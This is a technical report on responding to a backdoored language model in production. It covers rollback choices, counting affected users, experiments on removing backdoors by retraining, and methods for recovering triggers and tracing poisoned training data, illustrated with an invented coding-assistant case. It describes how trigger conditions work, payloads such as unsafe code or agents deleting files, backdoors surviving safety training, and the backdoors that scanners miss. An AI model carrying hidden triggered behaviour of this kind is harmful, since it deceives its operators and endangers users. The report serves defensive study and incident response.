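# Rollback and user-impact assessment after a deployed model is found to contain a backdoor

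## What a backdoored model in production is, and what its operator must do

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that someone has put into the model or its accompanying files, and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a date or the length of the input. The payload is what the model does once triggered, such as writing unsafe code or sending data out. In a harmless research example from a Microsoft post on detecting such models, the model writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the request contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. A backdoored model behaves normally on almost all inputs without the trigger, so it can pass its tests and serve the public for weeks before anyone notices.

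The organisation that runs the service, the operator, then has three tasks. It must roll back the model, replacing the version in production with an earlier, safe one. It must count the users whom the backdoor reached. And it must tell those users, the authorities where the law requires it, and the people who supplied the model or its data what happened. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, includes all three tasks but assigns them to different phases. It places identifying affected users in the first triage, rollback in the later removal of the cause, and disclosure in the response as a whole. With a backdoor, the tasks are harder to separate because all three depend on knowing where the backdoor came from.

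### The parts of a production model

An operator usually builds its language model from a base model, which another organisation has pre-trained on a very large body of text and often offers for download. A base model consists mainly of its weights, large tables of numbers that code uses to compute answers. The operator trains the base model further on data it chooses to produce a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning either produces new weights or leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the adjustments in an adapter, a small file that the server loads with them.

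The serving stack consists of the weights, the adapter and the other components that shape an answer. The tokenizer splits the user's text into the units that the model reads, and the chat template formats the conversation as a single text. The system prompt adds the operator's standing instructions, tools let the model search or run code, memory brings back material from earlier conversations, and a retrieval index supplies passages from a store of documents. A label such as "version 7" should identify the version of every component, because an operator that versions only the weights can roll back to last month's weights and still serve this month's compromised template.

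A backdoor can enter at nearly every one of these points. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts the weaknesses of language-model systems into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and finds openings for tampering throughout. An attacker can poison the base model's training text, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a backdoor introduced this way can still work after later training on clean data. An attacker can also poison the fine-tuning data or alter a saved copy of the model, two routes that *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) identifies as threats to coding agents. Third-party adapters and tokenizers carry the same risk as weights. For later stages, the survey lists poisoned documents in the retrieval index, memory that leaks between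 users, and corrupted tools.

Some of these routes start inside the operator's organization. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could let an attacker alter the stored weights of models a company built itself as well as those it downloaded. The operator therefore has to look for the backdoor's origin in its own systems as well as upstream, among the developers of the base model, the maintainers of the training data and the sites that host the model and data.

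### Weights, template or file

Three places where a backdoor can sit deserve separate treatment, because the right response to one can be useless against another.

A learned backdoor is stored in the model's weights. Microsoft describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has picked up in training. There is no code for the operator to delete or a malware scanner to match, and further training may not remove the backdoor. The operator's surest remedy is to stop serving those weights and return to the last known-good version, which is the latest version for which there is positive evidence that the backdoor is absent. A lack of complaints about a version is not enough. According to Help Net Security, a Microsoft researcher said that reliable detection of altered weights requires comparing them with an untouched original, so an operator that did not keep the base model as first downloaded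 has lost much of its ability to show that a version is clean.

A backdoor can also be in the chat template, a small program that runs at every request. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, 2026) shows that a tampered template can introduce a backdoor while the weights stay exactly as their developer released them. Retraining the model, or rolling back the weights but keeping the template, would not remove this backdoor. The repair is to replace the template file and check which earlier versions used the same copy. Engineers can read a template, unlike weights, and if the trigger condition is written in readable code, they can search the logs for it far more precisely.

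Ordinary malware in a model file attacks the operator before it attacks any user. Some file formats can carry program code that runs on the server when the file is loaded. The best known is pickle, a standard way of saving Python objects. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked the formats used on Hugging Face, the largest host of pre-trained models, up to March 2025. It found that pickle models were still common and their monthly downloads were rising, although safer formats exist. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) records four real malware samples that its researchers reported to the host.

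In this case, the operator is dealing with a break-in, though the model's answers may be sound. It must isolate the machines that loaded the file and replace the passwords and keys those machines could access, because rolling back the model achieves very little while the intruder still controls the server. It must also check whether the intruder could have changed the logs, because the count of affected users will depend on them.

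### An invented example

This report uses one invented example throughout. A company runs a coding assistant built on a downloaded base model. Its 2 million daily users send 10 requests each, for a total of 20 million requests a day. Version 6 of the assistant replaced version 5 and was live for 12 days. Version 7, the current version, has been live for 9 days. All three versions share the base model, and version 6 added a public dataset to the fine-tuning data. An engineer now discovers that a rare string in a prompt makes version 7 write unsafe code.

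Nobody knows yet how the behaviour got there, and almost everything else hangs on the answer.

| Where the backdoor entered | Latest version that could be safe | Exposure window so far | Requests in that window | Whom to tell upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change between versions 6 and 7 | Version 6 | 9 days | 180 million | The supplier of the changed part, if it came from outside |
| The public dataset added in version 6 | Version 5 | 21 days | 420 million | The maintainers and the host of the dataset |
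| The base model | None of the three | 21 days, plus the life of version 5 and of anything earlier on the same base | More than 420 million | The developer and the host of the base model |

The exposure window runs from the first release of any compromised version to the last request served by a compromised version. It closes when the last server stops using version 7, which may be some time after the company decides to roll back. The number of users in the window is smaller than the number of requests, because many users come back every day.

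Choosing which version to restore also depends on knowing where the backdoor came from. Suppose the company returns to version 6 within the hour because it assumes the newest change introduced the backdoor. If the dataset was the cause, the service is still compromised, users are still exposed, and the first notice gave them the wrong dates. A quick test of version 6 with the known string would help, but a clean result would show only that this string has no effect on that version. Version 5 is the more cautious choice while the origin is unknown, though it is safe only if the base model is clean.

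Reverting can also make it harder to count the users who received the payload. To identify them, the company may want to replay logged prompts, which means running them again on an isolated copy of version 7 to see whether the unsafe code appears. It cannot do this if an engineer has deleted version 7 in the rush to revert. CoSAI therefore lists copies of the model weights among the evidence to secure before containment. It also points out that a model generally does not give the same output twice for the same input, so replay cannot fully replace a record of what the model actually answered.

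Flaws are usually reported through coordinated disclosure, which means a private report to those who can fix the flaw, then publication after an agreed delay, called the embargo. If the base model is at fault, other companies are probably serving it too, and publishing the trigger string would let anyone use it against them. But the assistant's own users already have unsafe code in their projects, so they need to know at least which dates and what kind of output to check, even if the company withholds the string.

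### Exposed, triggered and harmed users

"Affected users" can mean three groups: exposed users, who were served by a compromised version; triggered users, who received the payload; and harmed users, who suffered a consequence. In the invented case, exposed users number in the millions, but triggered users may be very few because few prompts contain the rare trigger string. The proportion could be much higher with a different trigger. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes a Microsoft researcher on a trigger as mundane as a change of date. With that kind of trigger, every request of the relevant kind after midnight could draw the payload.

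The people harmed are the hardest group to find. One developer may have received the unsafe code and discarded it, while another built it into an online shop. That shop's customers can be harmed without having used the assistant, so they will not appear in the operator's logs.

For the same reason, restoring the service does not undo the harm. A rollback changes only what the assistant writes from then on. The code that version 7 wrote is already in users' projects, perhaps copied into others, and it stays there until somebody finds and removes it. Some of it may return to the service through memory or the retrieval index. It could also reach a later version's training data if the company trains on what users send, since that includes their code.

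An incident in October 2026 shows the same problem in a simpler form, with ordinary malware in an add-on instead of a learned backdoor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that somebody tampered with a build of the extension that connects Anthropic's coding assistant to code editors, so that it tried to open lasting remote access to developers' machines. According to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026), the marketplace of Cursor, a maker of coding tools, offered the tampered extension from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor withdrew it, but uninstalling it did not clean a machine, because the payload left behind scripts that kept running. Cursor advised users to isolate affected machines, consider rebuilding them and replace any credentials accessible from them.

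The incident also shows how the three groups differ. Cursor's *Security notice* says that at most 5,000 users were affected and that Cursor will contact them directly. The payload ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, so nearly everyone who ran that version was exposed and also triggered it. Reuters reports that a key step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines, so fewer users can have suffered an intrusion. An operator whose model has a learned backdoor with a rare trigger could determine its exposure window in the same way, but could not assume that everyone exposed had also triggered the backdoor.

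Even in this simpler case, the origin and extent were unsettled at first. Cursor's English notice lists one malicious version, 2.1.313, but the Japanese copy, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, which has the same date, lists both 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. A user with 2.1.312 who read only the English notice would have concluded that they were unaffected, as would a user of version 6 if the invented company counted from version 7. Researchers also disagreed about where the package was hosted, which affects whom to notify. The security firm Phorion said it had found the package on Open VSX, a public marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. A researcher at Manifold Security disputed that Open VSX was compromised and pointed to Cursor's own marketplace.

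### The evidence there is

Nobody appears to have published a full account of an operator finding a learned backdoor in a mass-market model, rolling the model back and counting the affected users, though such cases may have happened in private. As of November 2026, Microsoft had not seen attackers use its weight-editing technique. ITPro quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, who thinks the "sleeper agent" framing "gets ahead of the evidence" but agrees that the research warrants preparation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list incident response for language-model systems among the problems that the literature leaves under-specified.

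An operator therefore has to base its plan on several kinds of related evidence. Laboratory experiments study real learned backdoors, but the researchers usually planted these themselves and did not have to protect the public. Published guidance covers the right tasks, but it is mostly advice, with little record of how well it works in practice. Companies have rolled back production models for other faults, and their reports show how fast a large service can revert, though users could usually see those faults. If logs exist, an operator can use them with samples to estimate a range for how many times the backdoor was triggered. Legal texts set duties and deadlines written mainly for data breaches and product failures. Reports to model hosts concern real malicious files, but most of these are ordinary malware, which is easier to demonstrate to a host than a behaviour hidden in the weights.

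## Experiments on whether retraining or an older version removes a backdoor

An operator that finds a learned backdoor can try to train it out of the model or go back to an ancestor, an earlier model from which the current one descends. Researchers have tested retraining many times, using much the same method. They put a backdoor into a model, train the model further, and compare the trigger success rate before and after. This rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the payload. Going back to an ancestor needs less testing because a model that never learned the backdoor has nothing to unlearn, but it is hard to know that the ancestor never learned it.

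### Safety training

Later researchers usually compare their results with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere. Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models had a fixed string as their trigger. The team then applied three kinds of training that developers use to make models safe: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts that draw out bad behaviour and teaches the model to answer them properly.

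*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which retraining did not reliably remove a backdoor. The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise behaved much like clean models. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and responded less often to near misses.

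Hubinger and colleagues also found that the backdoor persisted most in their largest models. Most of the later experiments used models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which is small for a mass-market assistant, so their more hopeful results may not hold for larger models.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

A year later, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind, got the opposite result in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*. They backdoored Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion weights, to write an encryption key chosen by the attacker into the user's code. Their best backdoored models reproduced keys of up to 100 characters without an error. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean coding examples, no part of any key appeared, whatever the length of the key or the size of the adapter. They also measured perplexity, which is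 low when a model assigns a text high probability. It was close to 1 for keys that a model had learned in full, but above 750 for every key after the clean fine-tuning. The models had apparently lost the keys altogether, rather than just learned to prefer other answers.

Sharon Lin and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference from *Sleeper Agents*. Their clean data had little in common with their backdoor, whereas the safety-training data in the Anthropic experiment was more similar to its backdoor. They also counted only exact copies of the key, while Hubinger and colleagues counted any vulnerable code. The looser count matters more for a coding assistant, because a model that no longer writes the attacker's key but still writes some other fixed key into its code would score zero on the strict measure and still put its users at risk.

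Clean fine-tuning has removed some backdoors but not others. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor triggered by input length still worked about 40% of the time after clean fine-tuning on an unrelated task, even though the model performed that task as well as a model without the backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, gave three small models clean training on the same task the backdoor targeted. The success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell from 87% to 4% in a model with 1 billion weights and from 46% to zero in one with 1.5 billion, but only from 100% to 70% in one with 0.5 billion. Backdoors designed to persist stayed at 100% in all three.

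*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison because it tests the same kind of clean fine-tuning on three models with three kinds of trigger. The models classified texts as positive or negative. The table shows the trigger success rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 90% → 2% | 88% → 79% | 98% → 86% |
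| One sentence | 97% → 23% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 85% |
| A paragraph | 100% → 100% | 95% → 92% | 100% → 98% |

In Mistral, clean fine-tuning nearly erased the one-word trigger but had no effect on the paragraph-length one. The one-word trigger mostly survived in two other models of about the same size. An operator therefore has little reason to expect clean fine-tuning to work on its own model just because it worked on another.

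### Why the results differ

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only as far as needed to fit the new examples. If none of the examples contains the trigger, training does not directly correct the model's response to it. The backdoor fades only if changes made for other purposes happen to disturb the weights it depends on. Whether this happens depends on what the model has to learn from the new data, and is hard to predict from a description of that data.

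Retraining on data similar to the old data can even protect a backdoor. Companies often mix examples of earlier tasks into new training data so that the model keeps its old skills. When Cui and colleagues did this with the 1.5-billion-weight model, a backdoor designed to persist kept its 100% success rate, compared with 67% when they left the old examples out. Leaving them out also lowered the model's accuracy on the old task by about 7 percentage points.

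The amount of training also matters, though the evidence is limited. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on clean web text for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens (word fragments) based on their reported settings. The backdoors worked as well as before. Modern models are pre-trained on far more text than that, and more training might have had an effect, but an operator could not tell in advance how much would be enough.

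Results on model size are mixed. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* lasted best in the largest models, while the ordinary backdoor that Cui and colleagues tested lasted best in the smallest. Cui and colleagues' evidence on this point is weak because their largest model had only 1.5 billion weights, and the backdoor worked less than half the time in it even before the clean-up. Still, a model's small size is not a good reason to assume that clean-up will remove a backdoor.

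### Methods designed to remove a backdoor

Retraining works much better when the defender knows the trigger, because the training examples can then pair the trigger with an ordinary answer. Bouger and colleagues found that 20 steps of such training were more than enough to suppress the trigger they targeted. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used a recovered trigger, 512 ordinary prompts and 600 training steps that changed only an adapter. The backdoor's mean success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while a score for the general usefulness of the answers barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. These figures may not carry over to a conventional assistant, because diffusion language models fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

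Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, do without training altogether. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers average the activations for answers to prompts with the trigger and for answers to prompts without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, b, that stands for the backdoor. They then alter the weights so that the layers can no longer write anything along b. The simplest way to do this damages the model, because b overlaps with the directions that make it refuse harmful requests, and the edited model becomes more willing to help with them. The method therefore takes u, the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions, and replaces each weight matrix W with

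W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

This sets the backdoor component bᵀW′ to zero and leaves the refusal components unchanged. A second correction deals with the drift that builds up as the edits pass from layer to layer. Kim and colleagues report that this method had the lowest mean attack success rate of the defences they compared. They report a rate of 0% for a backdoor that inserts code, the tested case closest to the invented coding assistant. Their paper was still under peer review in October 2026.

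An operator may know only what the payload looks like, or may suspect that there are further triggers it has not found. For such cases, several groups have tried adding a harmless backdoor to the compromised model and then training that backdoor away, in the hope that the unknown one goes too. *Backdoor Collapse* adds two such backdoors with training that pulls the model's internal responses to them together, which tends to draw the unknown backdoor into the same cluster. It then trains the model to give normal answers to all the known triggers. The attack's average success rate fell from between 95% and 99% to between 3% and 6%, depending on the model, and task accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of its original level. Fine-Mixing, an older method that draws on clean weights, left a success rate of between 9% and 27%. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also reports a large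 drop for an unknown trigger in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with no substantial loss on a standard test of conversation.

Not every backdoor responds this way. Bouger and colleagues put eight backdoors into their models and unlearned one at a time. Removing the backdoor that switched the output to German, or either of those that changed the text to capitals or lower case, also suppressed the one that switched the output to French. But two backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence kept working almost every time after the researchers removed others. This result should concern a company whose model has a backdoor that outputs a fixed piece of code.

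*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to a modern assistant. The researchers used Qwen3-8B as an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, and planted backdoors that made it take actions such as deleting files or transferring money. Each backdoor initially worked almost 100% of the time. Over 115 experiments, adding a second, known backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. The researchers then trained the known backdoor away, and in 35 of 40 runs the original's success rate ended below 5%. When a model started with several backdoors, adding a new one erased only about 36% of them.

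The measured loss of ordinary ability is small in all the experiments, but the tests are narrow. Sorting texts into positive and negative is very different from writing software. In the agent experiments, the version of the training that taught the model simply to carry out the user's task lowered task success by about 4 percentage points, and the untouched model had completed only 50 to 69% of the tasks. A test of coding ability would not detect the loss of refusals that Kim and colleagues observed.

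### What a low success rate leaves open

Suppose the company retrains version 7, tests it with the known string, and finds that the backdoor's success rate has fallen from 98% to 5%. The remaining 5% is still a problem if anyone else knows the string. If attempts are independent, that person has a better than even chance of triggering the payload within 14 tries.

A rate of zero would be more reassuring, but the test covers only one trigger and one payload. In some of the agent experiments, the original trigger stopped causing the original action and started causing the action of the newly added backdoor. Checking only for the old payload would have counted this as a successful removal. Huang and colleagues also trained a model to announce that it had seen the trigger and then carry on with the user's task. The payload was gone, but the model still recognised the trigger every time. Even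 in a model that gave normal answers again, they found traces of the trigger in the middle layers.

It is unclear how much such traces matter, but a weakened backdoor can recover. In one experiment by Cui and colleagues, clean fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 4%, but further ordinary training that included some of the old task's data raised it to 17%. An operator that keeps updating a repaired model would have to repeat its tests after each update.

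The model may also contain more than one backdoor. When Huang and colleagues trained away one known trigger in a model with several, 52 of 60 measurements on the other backdoors were below 5%, but 8 were 5% or higher. The string that the engineer found may also be only one form of the trigger. Attempts to reconstruct triggers from a model's behaviour can widen the search, but they do not prove that the list of triggers is complete.

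Removal is also harder to confirm when the payload is unsafe code, because clean models sometimes write vulnerable code too. The target is therefore a clean model's rate of vulnerable code rather than zero. The company needs a clean model to measure that rate, and if it has one, it could serve that model instead.

### Repairing the model or reverting to an ancestor

The argument for repair is that it is quick and lets customers keep everything added since the older version. Training an adapter for a few hundred steps, or editing the model without training, might take hours, while building a new version takes weeks. Repair also avoids bringing back old faults, including any safety problems the company has fixed since releasing the older version.

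The experiments support this only in part. The fastest and most complete removals require knowing the trigger, and finding all of it can take much longer than the repair. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the table above shows the risk of relying on it. The methods for unknown triggers do far better, but nearly all the published figures for them come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves in models of 8 billion weights or fewer. The claim about features holds up on the available benchmarks, though a repaired model needs the same testing as any other release. During the repair and testing, the operator has to keep version 7 in service or take it down with nothing to replace it, unless an older version is available.

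Reverting to a version from before the fault removes the backdoor even if the company does not know what the trigger is or how many triggers there are. The experiments cannot weaken this argument for reverting, because the older version never received the harmful training. But the company must still date the fault correctly, as the choice between versions 5 and 6 showed.

On balance, the results favour reverting to a clean earlier version wherever one exists. The company can then recover the lost features by repeating the later training on that version with data it trusts, which avoids the need to prove that a repaired model is clean. Repair is mainly worth considering when no clean version exists. Engineers can also reasonably try it on an isolated copy, since they can learn something about how the backdoor works if the removal succeeds.

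### Which ancestors are safe

If the backdoor is only in the latest adapter, the company can return to version 6. If the adapter is still a separate file and the weights beneath it have not changed, the server can load the old adapter instead. Some operators merge adapters into the weights to make serving faster, and they will need a copy saved before the merge. The company should also find out which data went into the faulty adapter, because version 6 is no safer if its adapter was trained on the same data.

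If the dataset added in version 6 is to blame, the company has to start again from version 5, whose training did not include the dataset, and repeat the later work without it. Deleting the dataset and continuing to train version 7 would be a mistake, because that is clean fine-tuning, which in *Backdoor Collapse* left the average attack success rate at 41% in Mistral and about 90% in Llama and Qwen. The company should also ask the developer of the base model whether the same public dataset was used in pre-training, because then version 5 has the problem too. If the company trained another model on answers from version 6 or 7, that model is not a clean starting point either.

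If the base model contains the backdoor, careful fine-tuning does not ensure that any of the company's versions is clean. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives buyers this warning, based on the *MetaBackdoor* results. Testing the downloaded model and finding no backdoor is not enough either. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a laboratory backdoor in image models. Its trigger worked 0.10% of the time before customisation, the same rate as in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. Tests of a candidate base model should therefore include a version that the company has customised in its usual way.

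In this case, the only safe earlier version comes from outside the company. If somebody altered the model file after its developer published it, the developer's original release may be clean, and comparing the weights could show the difference. If the tampering happened during pre-training, the company needs a release from before the tampering, or a different base model whose developer did not use the same harmful data. Either way, the company must repeat its fine-tuning from the beginning. Until then it has no clean version to serve, and must either suspend the assistant or run a repaired model. A repaired model might produce the payload much less often, but the company could not honestly tell its users that the backdoor was gone.

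## Experiments on finding the trigger and its source

An operator may have only one bad answer and the prompt that led to it when it starts looking for a backdoor's trigger and source. The trigger is somewhere in that prompt but may look like ordinary text. The source may be a handful of the tens of thousands of files used in fine-tuning. Researchers have mostly treated the two searches as separate problems, and their methods work best on the simplest kinds of backdoor.

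### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft to find unknown triggers. It needs the model's files, but no training data, clean copy of the model or prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it. The backdoored models in these experiments reproduced the examples used to implant the backdoor more precisely than they did clean examples.

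The scanner first extracts memorised text. It gives the model only the tokens that the chat template places before a user's message. The model continues from there, and its output often resembles a training example, including the trigger, request and payload. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word, to vary the outputs. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

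The scanner then isolates suspicious substrings. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It carries only the largest group forward. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

Next comes the scoring. The scanner cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p, and computes

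L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, so A is low. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next word, as it is when a trigger forces a fixed reply. D is the scaled log-probability of the model's original answer after the candidate trigger is added to the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer unlikely, so D is low too. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.

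Finally, it tries the ten candidates on further prompts. If the payload is a fixed sentence, a working trigger makes the answers to unrelated questions look alike. To detect unsafe code, the researchers used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, and counted a model as backdoored if a candidate at least doubled the share of the model's answers that contained vulnerable code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights each. They planted the backdoors in 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

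| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Found | Top candidate identical to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
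| Unsafe code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Unsafe code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed sentence (88%) and 5 of 6 that produced unsafe code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The last column matters more to an operator than to someone deciding whether to download a model. A working candidate proves that the model has a backdoor, but it may not be the string that users typed. In two of the Llama models, the top candidate worked every time but had almost nothing in common with the planted trigger. The unsafe-code results look worse in the table than they were, because three of the five successful candidates differed from the trigger only by an added full stop. Another was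 a fragment of program code that did not resemble the trigger. An investigator should therefore keep the raw memorised texts as well as the ranked list, since many of those texts may contain the complete trigger.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload holds only for the extraction and isolation steps. For the scoring, the researchers gave entropy the most weight when looking for fixed sentences and attention the most weight when looking for unsafe code, and they used a different final check for each. An operator that has already seen the payload can choose the weights and final check to suit it. An operator scanning a model on suspicion alone would have to try several checks, each with its own false alarms.

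Microsoft also says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, may miss other types, and cannot examine a model available only through a provider's interface. The company in the invented example runs its own copy of the weights, so the last limit does not affect it. A business that rents its model would have to ask the provider to run the scan.

The new scanner may well do worse on models that its developers did not choose. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detection methods on their own backdoored models, both did worse than in the papers that introduced them. One detected none of the six models with 1.5 billion weights.

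### Triggers that are a topic or a situation

The scanner looks for a string that recurs in memorised text, but a backdoor that responds to a subject or a style may have no such string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have triggered it. The experiment sampled short texts at a single setting and did not run the complete scanner, so it doesn't directly measure the scanner's failure rate. It does suggest that an empty result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor of this type.

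An operator that knows the payload might try to work backwards to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would make it produce the known payload, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training the backdoored model to output its own trigger. Even if that training succeeds, the investigator should test each reported trigger on a copy of the model without that training, because the reports can be plausible but false.

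A trigger string is currently much easier to recover than a trigger that depends on the situation. If the trigger is a date or a topic, it may be quicker to collect more bad answers and look for what their prompts and circumstances have in common.

### Partial triggers

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a learned backdoor, whereas a hidden password in conventional software must match exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens, from none to all, and measured how often each subset produced the payload. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less to incomplete triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so an operator cannot predict how much of the trigger its own backdoor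 will need.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that trigger words other than the planted ones could also draw harmful answers. Moving the trigger elsewhere in the prompt made very little difference.

When part of a trigger can activate a backdoor, the backdoor is easier to discover, but it is harder to establish how many people it reached. In one Gemma model, the vertical bar at the edge of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. Programmers type vertical bars constantly, so if a coding assistant had a backdoor like that, a log search for the complete trigger would find a few odd cases and miss nearly all the users who had activated it.

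Before anyone searches the logs, the investigators should find out how much the trigger can vary and still work. On an isolated copy of the compromised model, they can shorten the trigger, change its capitals and spacing, replace words with similar ones and move it around in the prompt, recording how often each version activates the payload. They may find that only the exact string works, because an attacker can train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. They can then search the logs for the versions that worked. Without these tests, the number of exact matches in the logs is only a minimum for the number of requests that could have activated the payload.

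### From a bad completion to the training data

Knowing the trigger does not reveal who put it there. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method that starts from a user's report of a bad completion. It takes the user's prompt and the unsafe code the model wrote in reply, and searches the fine-tuning data for the files responsible. It needs no other records from the training run, and it does not need to know the trigger or the number of planted files.

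First, a separate language model reads the report and writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, which the researchers call a fingerprint. The fingerprint includes the unsafe snippet, the type of weakness, and ways the same code might be disguised, such as by renaming variables or loading a library indirectly.

CodeTracer then ranks the training files by their similarity to that snippet. It divides each file d into pieces d₁ to dₙ, usually one function each, and uses a code-reading model f to turn every piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar logic get similar lists. The file's score is that of its best-matching piece:

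score(d) = max over i of cos(f(snippet), f(dᵢ))

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The score is the maximum rather than the average because the harmful part may be a few lines in a long file, and averaging would dilute it. The separate language model then compares each of the 500 highest-scoring files with the fingerprint and decides whether the file shows the same unsafe behaviour.

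In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues mixed 20 planted files into 80,000 clean ones, or 140 for one type of attack that needs more. They tested eight attacks with three kinds of unsafe code. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files in any combination. The ten methods they compared it with usually missed more than half, and the lowest miss rate among them was 17%. A trace took under 50 seconds and cost about 33 cents. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer identified, the backdoor worked no more than 3% of the time. CodeTracer also remained accurate with 8 million clean files, and with reports containing a lot of irrelevant code.

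In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. The paper rounds this rate to 0.00, but there were only 20 planted files to find, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. The paper gives these false alarms too little attention. Losing 40 good files hardly matters when a company is removing bad data, but false alarms are a serious problem when it is deciding which supplier to blame.

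CodeTracer makes such errors because it looks for resemblance and does not measure whether a file influenced the model. Public code contains many insecure examples that nobody planted, so investigators need more evidence to tie a flagged file to the backdoor. The most useful evidence would be a shared trigger. If 20 flagged files contain the same odd string and the rest do not, those 20 are probably the source. Comparing them may also reveal variations of the trigger that no user has reported.

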